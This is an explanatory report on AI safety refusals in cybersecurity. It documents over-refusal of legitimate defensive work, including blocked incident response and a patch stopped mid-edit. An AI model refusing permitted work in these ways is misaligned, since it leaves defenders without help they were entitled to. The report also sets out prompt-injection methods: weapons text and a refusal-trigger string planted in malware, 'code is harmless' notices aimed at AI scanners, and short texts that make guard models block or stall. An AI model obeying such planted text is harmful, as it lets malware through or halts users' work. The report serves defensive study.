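The study gives good reason to think that claiming authorisation did not help, but its evidence that such claims backfire is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The paper describes rewriting requests that a model had refused, but does not report resending them unchanged for comparison. Models sometimes answer on a second attempt what they refused on the first, so chance may account for some of the fall in refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 percent for requests with both an attack word and an authorisation claim, appears to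 rest on only about ten requests.

### How far to trust the rates

A program counted the refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. The program may therefore have overcounted most in the tasks that involve the most discussion of attacks, which also had the highest refusal rates.

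Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. They judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the program flagged 50 percent. The reported agreement implies that about 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about 5 refusals.

The overall rate is not necessarily an upper bound, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are. If 5 percent of the 2,099 answers the program left unflagged in the full study were also misses, they would roughly cancel its false alarms. An overall rate near 12 percent is therefore plausible, but the ranking of the tasks is less certain.

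The study also can't show whether a refusal ever led to a breach. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but report no result. A student whose question was refused could rephrase it or do the work by hand.

An agent working alone might have neither option. Campbell and colleagues worry that such an agent would leave a system exposed and still report that it had finished. They didn't test any agents, but the concern is reasonable, especially since an attacker can put text in malware to provoke a refusal.

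All three models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current products. Newer models may be better at judging context, but classifiers like Fable 5's can now also block cybersecurity requests.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, safeguards blocked people who were responding to a real attack. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that other people share, describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) how AI agents broke into part of its systems over a weekend. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done.

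Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the company credentials in it, inside the company.

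According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused "a large part of that work". Fable 5's strict launch safeguards had already become a joke among security workers, according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The attacker was a combination of OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, says OpenAI had removed the guardrails for a test. The defenders therefore faced restrictions that the attacking models did not, although both companies normally impose them.

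The incident doesn't show that the refusals made the damage worse. Talos says that switching models delayed the response, but not by how much, and Hugging Face didn't mention a delay in its original disclosure. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital whose model refused to help might have no substitute ready. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model of their own before an incident, and said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

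Refusals can interrupt routine maintenance too. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it while it was making the change. He used GLM 5.3, a later open-weight model, to confirm and repair the flaw. This is one angry blog post, so it shows that such blocks happen but not how often.

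### What the usual over-refusal tests miss

Researchers were measuring over-refusal well before the Scale study. Two well-known tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist largely of harmless requests that sound sensitive, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. In August 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still used both, testing models on 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 prompts from OR-Bench.

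Classic over-refusal tests no longer reveal much about the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six commercial models through them and found that the results left little room for improvement.

Models can still respond very differently to the same professional questions. In the biology tests of *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7 percent of the time. The tests included only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so these rates are not reliable estimates for biology as a whole. The totals imply that both models refused the other, less benign prompts every time, so Opus 4.7's greater strictness affected only benign requests in this test.

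A developer's model could therefore do well on XSTest and still refuse requests from many biologists or security analysts. To find out, the developer would have to test the model on requests from people who do that work, as Scale did.

### Checking who is asking

Developers reply that a correct explanation of how to exploit a flaw helps an attacker as much as a defender. Attackers will learn to pose as defenders if a model answers everyone who sounds like one.

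Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent instead of reacting to how a request sounds. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the security company Irregular, argues against relying on intent alone. It proposes that developers weigh how much an answer would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. It also criticises bans on whole topics because they restrict legitimate defenders and can fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into parts.

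Irregular's approach would help with requests that are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, or the reverse. It can't determine whether a model should answer the hospital administrator's question, because attackers and defenders would want the same answer and it is impossible to tell from the text which of them is asking.

Verified-access programmes try to supply the missing information by checking the user's identity and job. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, the company's verification is for work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building tools for simulated attacks. The company blocks work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and self-service applicants can't get that restriction changed.

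Anthropic and OpenAI now offer several levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme describe.

| Level | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations |
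| Anthropic Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals, companies and governments |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research | Approved organisations |

For Defense Access, individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of real testing work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic also stores data from everyone in the programme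 to watch for misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption.

According to its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, log in with a physical security key, and pass an identity check. Biometric Update reports that the check includes government ID. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

An attacker would find these checks much harder to fake than the students' claims of authorisation. Misuse should also be rarer among verified users than among the public, so by the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section, an even larger share of the flags against verified users would be wrong. That supports looser safeguards for them.

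An attacker could still steal a verified account, or an approved employee could misuse one. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Both companies also warn that safeguards may block some legitimate work even after approval, but neither states in its guide how often this happens.

Verification can also take longer than an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through several of its internal systems in one weekend. A defender who applies after discovering a break-in may have to do the most urgent work without access.

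Approved defenders don't always get fewer refusals on the best models. OpenAI presents Daybreak Blue as suitable for incident response, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards at that level. To get fewer refusals on them, a user needs Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. A Blue user must choose between the newest models and an older one that refuses less. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its powerful Mythos models even in Defense Access.

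The verification process can also fail. OpenAI admits that it removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault. They then had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Attackers can choose another model

Attackers don't have to apply for verified access, because they can use an open-weight model that refuses less. Cisco Talos names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as readily available examples, and says people can also remove an open-weight model's refusal training, a technique called abliteration. If such a model gives attackers everything they need, a commercial model's refusals slow defenders down without protecting anyone.

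How serious this objection is depends on how far ahead the guarded models are. Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but gives no measurements. In June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable, security leaders made a similar argument in the letter Axios reported. They said several other models, including China's Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the ability that had alarmed US officials.

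However, the security expert Alex Stamos told Axios that only Anthropic's restricted Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. If he is right, refusing the simpler requests did little to stop attackers, but restricting the most advanced abilities kept attackers from using abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. That supports looser safeguards for common defensive tasks and stricter ones for abilities that open-weight models still lack.

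Defenders can use open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did, which reduces the harm that refusals do to them. The remaining harm falls mostly on organisations that haven't prepared. Cisco Talos points out that most security teams lack the specialists to run a model themselves and that buying the hardware can take months. For teams that want to keep using commercial models, it suggests software that detects a refusal and automatically sends the request to a less restricted model that the team controls.

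## Text planted in files and web pages to make a model refuse

Nobody set out to cause the refusals described in the previous section, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose.

Suppose a company uses a model to check new software packages for malicious code. The model receives the company's instructions and the package's files as one input. If a file contains a passage about building a bomb, a safety layer may stop the model before it reports on the code. The package's author could therefore block the check by including such a passage.

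Planting text to make a model refuse is a form of prompt injection, but it requires less of the attacker than the familiar kind. An attacker who wants a model to approve a malicious file or send out a password has to get it to follow hidden instructions, which developers train models to ignore. Causing a refusal only takes text that a safety layer treats as dangerous. Even if the model identifies the text as a trick, a classifier may cut off its answer. Separate guard models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

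The attacker's gain depends on how the surrounding software handles the missing answer. Software that fails open treats "no problem reported" as a clean result and lets the malicious package through. If the software fails closed, the package stays out, but the attacker has found an easy way to interrupt other people's work.

### Anthropic's test string

Developers who build products on Claude have to handle refusals in their own software. When one of Anthropic's classifiers interrupts an answer, the software may receive half a sentence and a code that marks the refusal, but no explanation. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide to its programming interface, offered a string of characters that set off a refusal, so that developers could test their software without writing a dangerous request.

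The string also worked when other people supplied it. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When asked about a page that contained it, Claude paused the chat and cited its safety filters. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude away from code repositories, and Aphyr thought it would.

The string also had less benign uses. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that someone could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page or a log that a company's assistant would read later. A customer breaking a service's rules could add it to their own conversations to stop a model from checking them for violations. Frichette also cites malware that carried the string.

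Frichette blames the way developers connect Claude to untrusted text and doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability in Claude itself. That is only partly convincing. Developers did need to handle refusals properly, but Anthropic's system responded to a testing command even when it came from a web page Claude had fetched.

A single copy of the string could keep causing refusals long after Claude first read it. A language model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself, so the application stores the conversation and sends it again with every new message. Once the string was in the stored history, every later request included it and was refused, even if the user had changed the subject. Anthropic told developers in its guide to remove or change the refused turn before continuing. An application that didn't do this would stay blocked until somebody cleared its history, and if several people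 shared that history, one of them could block the application for everyone.

Antivirus makers have a comparable tool, the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. It is a harmless 68-character text that they have agreed to detect as if it were a virus, so that people can check their protection without handling a real virus. But an antivirus program should react only if the file begins with the test text and contains nothing else except a little blank space, so hiding the text inside a long document should have no effect. When an antivirus program does react, it reports the file as a threat, whereas Claude's refusal stopped the analysis and gave no verdict on the material.

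Frichette notes that, as of May 2026, the string no longer triggers a refusal, and by 13 May Anthropic had dropped it from *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the guide. The guide still warns that refusals will continue until the developer resets the conversation. An attacker who wants the same effect now needs text that the classifiers flag for its content.

### The weapons text in Hades

Hades, malware that contains text planted to make a model refuse, appeared in June 2026. It is a branch of Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that spread through npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. The malware steals passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and uses them to publish more infected packages. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 8 June attackers released malicious versions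 of six research packages in under a minute. Most of the packages' users work in universities and biotechnology companies.

Raj, who works at the security company Endor Labs, describes a JavaScript file of about 5.4 megabytes in one of these packages. Its first 99 lines are a comment asking for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons, and the malicious code follows on line 101. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so this one was presumably written for the people or AI tools that inspect the file.

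Researchers could see the comment's contents and position, but they had to infer its purpose. Socket, a security company, writes in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* that the comment "appears designed" for AI analysis and could make a poorly built scanner refuse, become confused or reach a conclusion too early. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, states more firmly that the text is there to trigger refusals. The security writer Bruce Schneier does too, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a short notice quoting Socket's report.

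Another security company, StepSecurity, interpreted the text differently, as an order to ignore the code below and report that the package is clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* repeats that account and presents a safety refusal as a second way the same kind of scanner could fail. StepSecurity and Raj both examined version 0.8.101 of the package ensmallen, so they should have been looking at the same file. The part of the comment that Raj quotes does ask for weapons instructions, but a 99-line comment could easily contain both kinds of text.

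Provoking a refusal is still the most likely purpose of the weapons passage. The attackers couldn't receive an answer from somebody else's scanner, so they can't have been seeking weapons instructions. But they haven't explained themselves, and their identity is uncertain. Zscaler reports that the worm's authors published its full source code on 12 May, after which anyone could adapt it. Other criminals can also easily copy the comment.

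### How models handled the files

The best evidence that the trick can work comes from JFrog, which sells software for managing and checking packages. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes an npm sample, from the same worm family, that opened with text about weapons systems. JFrog's researchers gave the same file to several models through chat services, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and to a model running on their own computer.

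Claude blocked the file in every setup. Google's Gemini analysed it in the chat service but blocked it when accessed through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of the open-weight model Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

Cohen also watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared. The model had begun to warn correctly about the malware, pointing out the suspicious code and even the planted text, when a safety layer replaced its unfinished analysis with a refusal. A more capable model would not have helped, because the layer would have discarded its warning too.

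Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes a test in which a user asked Anthropic's Fable to scan a Hades file and the chat was paused. The article calls the test unscientific and says nobody expects the trick to work widely, since companies will probably configure their scanning models better than an ordinary chat service.

An earlier experiment found no such effect. In March and April 2026, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the code of a harmless graphics program. Claude Opus 4.6 did not refuse to analyse it, and treated such text as unused code or an attempted prompt injection. But Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three trials when the program contained readable functions that looked like working malware.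 When he scrambled those functions, Opus 4.6 unscrambled and analysed them.

These results don't contradict JFrog's as sharply as they seem. Guzmán Lorenzo ran the weapons-text test only once, and a single success could occur even with a fairly high refusal rate. His text also differed from the attackers'. Anthropic had changed its safeguards in the meantime, at least for Fable 5, which launched the day after the Hades packages appeared. If its biology classifiers caused the paused chat, their wide safety margin made the attackers' job easier.

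His other trials suggest the wording of the request matters as much as the file. In one set, he gave Opus 4.6 a program that had misleading names but contained no malware, and it analysed the program in all five trials. When he presented the same task as a security question, it refused all five times, and when he presented it as a practical one, it refused once. He counted refusals with a script that searched for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which a useful warning might also contain, but the script's results matched his own judgment in the 10 answers he checked. He designed, ran and scored the experiments himself, and he operates a website whose code uses similar tricks against AI analysis.

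Nobody has published a success rate for the Hades text. Socket and JFrog don't report how many scanners refused to analyse an infected package, and neither identifies a package that reached a victim because of a refusal. Socket says its own AI scanner caught one package in the campaign, but that package contained only a small program that searched for the malicious file elsewhere on the computer. The planted text was in the malicious file, which the package didn't include, so the scanner never encountered it.

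Socket reports that the comment did not affect conventional detection by static analysis or by rules that look for suspicious behaviour. Static analysis examines a file without running it, for example by searching for known patterns or measuring how random the text looks, since scrambled code tends to be more random than ordinary code. Cohen lists several clues in the npm sample that could be found without a model, including a program set to run during installation in a package that was supposed to contain only type definitions, and so would normally have nothing to run.

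Endor Labs had six malicious packages quarantined on PyPI within half an hour of publication. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool, which is unusual for Python packages and an immediate warning sign. The quarantine still came too late to prevent all harm, because stolen data began arriving in the attackers' account about 20 minutes after publication. A refusal that sends a package to a human reviewer could therefore lead to harm if people can install the package while it waits.

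### Notices that tell the reviewer the code is safe

Cloudflare had already tested a related trick that uses planted text to persuade a model that code is safe. The company runs small programs called Workers that customers upload to its network, and it uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless.

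For Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), researchers added similar notices to 100 scripts they already knew were malicious or abusive. They spread the notices through each script as comments, varying the number from one to more than 1,000. They then asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 requests in all. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes them as either fast, inexpensive models or flagship models.

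A modest number of notices lowered some models' detection rates. The most vulnerable inexpensive model detected 90 percent of the original scripts but only 67 percent after the researchers added 20 notices. Very large numbers tended to have the opposite effect. With 1,000 notices, another inexpensive model flagged 91 percent of the scripts, and one flagship model's detection rate rose from 67 percent to 76 percent. One model's detection rate was also 14 percentage points higher when the notices were in Russian.

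Cloudflare also sorted the results by the share of each file that the notices took up, and by the size of the file.

| Scripts | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Original scripts, average across models | 67.3% |
| Notices make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Notices make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files smaller than 500 kilobytes | nearly 100% |
| Files larger than 3 megabytes, with or without notices | 12–18% |

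Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1 percent of a file. The last two rows of the table suggest that file size may explain the result instead. Twenty notices make up a much smaller share of a huge file than of a small one, so the group below 1 percent probably contained a disproportionate number of huge files, which the models usually misjudged anyway. The group above 25 percent probably contained mostly small files, which they nearly always judged correctly. Unless the researchers compared files of equal size, the difference between 53 and 99 percent can't show how much the notices mattered. In at least one size group, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

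The stronger finding is that attackers can bury a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate software library, and the models then either miss them or never receive them. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit the models' input limits, which may have removed some of the malicious code.

The experiment included no harmless scripts, so we can't tell from the detection rates how often the same models would have wrongly flagged an innocent customer's code. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100 percent. This matters most for the 99 percent figure, because a model that flags any file full of notices to AI tools might also flag an honest project that contains instructions for coding assistants. Cloudflare recommends checking the comments against what the code does, partly to avoid this mistake.

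The notices were meant to persuade, but with 1,000 or more of them, two flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict in the required format. Cloudflare excluded these malformed answers from its results by share of file, so those detection rates cover only the cases in which a model gave a usable answer. A company whose software accepted a script after an unusable answer would have let more through than those rates imply.

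Cloudflare's results are of little use for judging the classifiers that blocked JFrog's file, because Cloudflare tested models hosted on its own systems and warns that many other providers add checks before and after the model. Both the notices and the weapons text rely on a scanner reading everything in a file, but a scanner could resist the notices and still fail on the weapons text.

### What a scanner should do about planted text

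Both Cohen and Zscaler advise companies to keep untrusted material separate from the scanner's instructions. A developer can put the file inside a clearly marked block and tell the model to treat everything in it as evidence, never as instructions. This should help against text that tells the scanner to report a file as clean. It is less likely to prevent a refusal, because a classifier can react to a passage about weapons even inside a marked block. In JFrog's test, Claude refused no matter how the researchers supplied the file.

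Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, a step it calls trivial and highly effective. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the model loses little useful information, and the Hades text would have been removed before it reached any safety layer. But this step doesn't remove text elsewhere in a file, and it discards evidence, because a passage written to manipulate an AI reviewer already makes a file suspicious. A company can use that evidence by having a rule layer check the comments before they are removed.

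The most useful change is simply to have the scanner record a file as "not analysed" when the model refuses it, and pass the file to another check. Cohen recommends static analysis, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run without doing damage) or a person for this check. Zscaler advises companies to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse and never to clear it.

Software can easily mishandle a refusal because it doesn't look like a failure. In a newer version of its guide, Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives with the standard web code for a successful request. In a batch of requests, the system lists a refused one as "succeeded". A company that watches only for errors would miss the refusal. If its scanner then searched the empty answer for the names of threats, it would find nothing and might approve the file.

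If refused packages go to human reviewers, attackers can overload those reviewers. Suppose a package collection receives 10,000 new packages a day and its scanner refuses 10 of them, which two reviewers can easily inspect. An attacker who uploads 1,000 harmless packages with planted weapons text would increase the reviewers' work about a hundredfold, and a malicious package might wait days for review or get only a glance. Blocking every refused package automatically would remove the backlog but would also block some honest developers' work. The six packages that Raj describes serve genetics and related research, and legitimate documentation for such software might trigger a strict biology classifier even without planted text.

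Another remedy is to use a model that is allowed to read dangerous material. Such models already exist, since three of those JFrog tested analysed the whole file. Anthropic recommends that developers automatically retry a refused request on another of its models. In May it suggested Haiku 4.5 to developers who often met refusals from two of its larger models, because Haiku had "different usage restrictions". For malware scanning, the company needs to have already tested the second model on such files. If the same classifiers protect both models, the same text may stop both.

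Permission to do security work may not be enough either. The verified-access programmes described in the previous section loosen restrictions on cybersecurity, but the Hades text concerned biological and nuclear weapons. An approved malware analyst could still trigger the safeguards for those subjects, which developers have good reason to keep strict. A provider could instead offer a scanning service that reads any file but returns only a verdict and a list of suspicious features. That output would leave little room for weapons instructions, so the provider could safely let the model finish reading.

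## Guard models made to block or stall harmless work

When a developer puts a guard model between an agent and its tools, every action the guard covers has to wait for a verdict. A guard that wrongly labels an action unsafe blocks the work, and one that takes too long to answer delays it, even if the main model is working perfectly. Attackers can cause either failure with planted text, much as they can make a main model refuse, and researchers have measured both.

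More ordinary work now depends on such checks. In August 2026 Anthropic made one the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the check reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Safe actions go ahead, but if an action is risky, Claude has to look for another approach.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar check, handles many commands with fixed lists or a sandbox, so its classifier mostly examines actions that need judgment. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and sends its reasons to the agent, which can often find a safer method. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. An attacker who disabled a guard like this would stop only the actions it checks, though most jobs probably need some of them.

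### Short texts that trigger a guard

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied whether attackers could exploit a guard's mistaken blocks, as jailbreaks exploit the harmful content it misses. Their attacker wants the server to reject a particular person's requests, and can add text to those requests but cannot tamper with the server.

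An attacker would usually add the text to the prompt template, which is fixed wording that a program on the user's computer attaches to every request. The attacker might change the template through a flaw in the program, or persuade the user to download a template that already contains the text. If an agent adds the contents of files to its requests, the attacker might only need to control one of those files.

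In the most powerful version of the attack, the attacker also knows the guard's parameters. Llama Guard, Meta's series of guard models, is free to download, so an attacker can get its parameters. In another version, the attacker can only send requests and see the answers.

A plainly dangerous sentence would also trigger the guard, but a user who opened the template would notice it. The researchers therefore looked for short, seemingly meaningless texts, and many of those they found were about 30 characters long. They tested these texts on harmless general questions, programming tasks, and problems in maths, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of these requests that each model rejected.

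| Model | Attacker knows the parameters, text at the end | Attacker knows the parameters, text at a random place | Attacker can only send requests, text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | no test |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | no test |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9% | 94.3% | no test |
| GPT-3.5 | no test | no test | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | no test | no test | 15.5% |

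Llama Guard 3 still rejected over 97 percent of requests when the researchers banned special characters and a list of toxic words from the added text. It was also easier to trigger than the two older versions. Meta may have improved the guard's ability to catch harmful requests over this period, but the researchers conclude that developers had paid little attention to attacks that make a guard block harmless ones. The attack worked best on short requests, in which the added text makes up more of the guard's input.

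The tests in the last two rows used no separate guard, so they concern the refusals trained into OpenAI's models. GPT-4o may have resisted because it reasons better, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but they also had to use a weaker search against it because OpenAI doesn't publish its parameters. The weaker search did worse than the stronger one against Llama Guard 3.

An attacker needs a fairly good idea of which guard is in use. Texts developed on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 reject 65.8 percent of harmless requests, but they made the original Llama Guard reject only 27.8 percent and GPT-4o only 0.7 percent.

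The researchers also tried tampering with a model's training, which requires access to the training data or tools. Ten poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4 percent of harmless requests. They then used 20 examples to train it to refuse requests containing a particular innocent-looking sentence, and it refused 77.8 percent of those requests. The same methods made GPT-4o refuse 2.3 percent and 12.5 percent, respectively.

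Neither of the two defences the researchers tested was usable. One randomly changed the text before the guard read it, and the other added a counter-prompt designed to resist attacks. Both lowered the attack's success rate, though apparently never below 40 percent. But they also made the guard much worse at its normal job. Even without an attack, it caught less than 30 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 percent of harmless ones. The researchers otherwise advise protecting the user's computer in the normal ways and inspecting the templates by hand if many requests start failing.

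The severity of the threat depends on the access the attack requires. Someone who can rewrite files on a user's computer can usually do worse things than cause refusals. But this attack is hard to notice, because a user whose questions keep being refused may blame the service. Agents are more exposed because their tasks include reading strangers' files, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the attack on a working agent.

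### Making a guard deliberate for longer

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that needs much less access. The attacker only has to publish something that an agent will later read, such as a web page or a file in a public code project. They don't need to know the user's task, the guard's instructions or which model acts as the guard. The attacker aims to delay the guard's verdict, so the attack can succeed even if the verdict is correct.

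The researchers tested eight guards that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. One, TS-Guard-8B, is a purpose-built guard model. The other seven are LLM judges, meaning general-purpose models given a guard's instructions: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers developed their texts on TS-Guard alone, then tried them unchanged on the others.

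The planted text made the guards' analyses 13 to 63 times longer than their analyses of harmless material of the same length. The increase was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 40 to 63 times, and TS-Guard, at 40 to 50 times. For the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it was 16 to 28 times. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the longest analyses, with one average above 520,000 characters, about the length of a novel, for each decision on whether to allow an action. None of the eight models was among the most capable available in 2026, so the figures may not apply to guards built on more capable ones.

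### Why reasoning creates the exposure

A classifier that produces only a score does roughly the same amount of computing for any two texts of equal length. A reasoning guard writes an analysis one token at a time, and the length of that analysis depends partly on the material it is checking. Whoever wrote the material can therefore influence how much computing the guard does. Developers accept the variable length because the analysis can improve the verdict. For example, a guard that takes into account the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps can tell whether deleting a file is part of the task or sabotage.

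Attackers had already found ways to make ordinary language models write too much, mostly by distracting them with puzzles or other irrelevant work. Zhou and colleagues tried six of these methods on a guard based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none lengthened its analysis by more than 20 percent. The guard inspected the puzzles rather than trying to solve them. The new texts looked like part of the safety analysis, so the guard kept analyzing.

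When the researchers examined the internal activity of a guard caught in a loop, they found that it attended far more than usual to headings it had written earlier, and that its uncertainty about each next token fell by half. They interpret this as the guard mechanically filling in a template. The longer analysis therefore doesn't make the verdict any more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that stronger reasoning models get stuck for longer because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In a test with a web agent, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, by only 6.9. A model that already writes a lot has less room for a large relative increase, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers conclude from this test that how closely a model follows instructions matters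 more than how deeply it reasons.

### From a slow check to a stalled task

Even a modest delay per action becomes serious in a long task. Suppose a guard takes 2 seconds to check each action in a 50-action task, or 100 seconds in total. If planted text slows every check thirtyfold, each one takes a minute and checking the whole task takes 50 minutes.

The text may affect only some of the actions, for instance those the agent takes while a particular page is open. If n is the number of actions, t the normal time per check, k the slowdown and p the share of actions affected, the total checking time is

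n × t × (1 + p(k − 1))

If a fifth of the actions are affected, checking the same task takes 680 seconds, or about 11 minutes. An attacker will therefore do the most damage with text that stays in the agent's memory or that the agent reads repeatedly.

Zhou and colleagues measured slowdowns of this size in working agents. The averages are a better guide than the largest values, which come from single calls or tasks.

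| Agent | Where the planted text was | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Page of an online shop | Checking time | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| Coding agent | Project's introductory file | Reasoning tokens | 25.9 times | 36.3 times |
| Group of agents | Output of a tool | Checking time | 10.3 times | 106 times |
| Group of agents | Message between agents | Checking time | 8.0 times | 148 times |

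In the web test, an agent shopped on a site the researchers had built, whose pages contained text hidden from human visitors. The average check rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. For one checkout task, total checking time rose from about 10 seconds to almost 22 minutes.

The coding agent, OpenHands, uses the same model to write code and rate the risk of each action, with no separate guard. Zhou and colleagues calculate that text in a project's introductory file would raise the checking time for a typical task from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. The text also made the agent rate some harmless actions as high-risk, which would block them. It had rated none that way before. The file stays in the project, so it would affect every developer whose agent reads it later. These results may rest on very little data, because the researchers describe 20 programming tasks but their summary of the results counts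 only three for each location.

When several agents share a guard, a delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In one test, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and other agents waited about two minutes for their turn. The group completed 23 percent less work. The effect varied by subject, with planted text increasing the guard's output twelvefold on average in healthcare tasks and hardly at all in legal ones.

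### Fail open or fail closed

The obvious remedy is to limit how long each check can take. In the invented example, a 10-second limit would cap the total at 500 seconds, or a little over 8 minutes. The developer then has to decide whether to allow the action (failing open) or block it (failing closed) when a check times out.

Zhou and colleagues tried both in the online shop, with a limit of 30 seconds and ten shopping tasks.

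| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, chance could easily explain differences of one or two completed tasks. The number of timeouts is more informative. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. When it failed open, 10 of 11 checks timed out during one checkout, and the agent entered payment details and submitted the order almost without review. The purchase was legitimate, but a fraudulent one could have gone through the same way. In the tests with groups of agents, a guard that ran out of its token allowance passed malicious content it would normally have blocked.

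Commercial products use both policies. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the content filter on its Azure AI service is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response arrives with the standard success code, so the developer's software has to look for an error message inside it to detect that the text wasn't filtered. A developer who wants the system to fail closed can discard any response that contains this message.

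Claude Code mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, it doesn't automatically approve an action if the classifier is overloaded or gives an unreadable answer. Claude can try again or continue with work that skips the classifier, such as reading files, searching, and editing inside the project's folder. If the conversation becomes too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or ends the run if no user is present.

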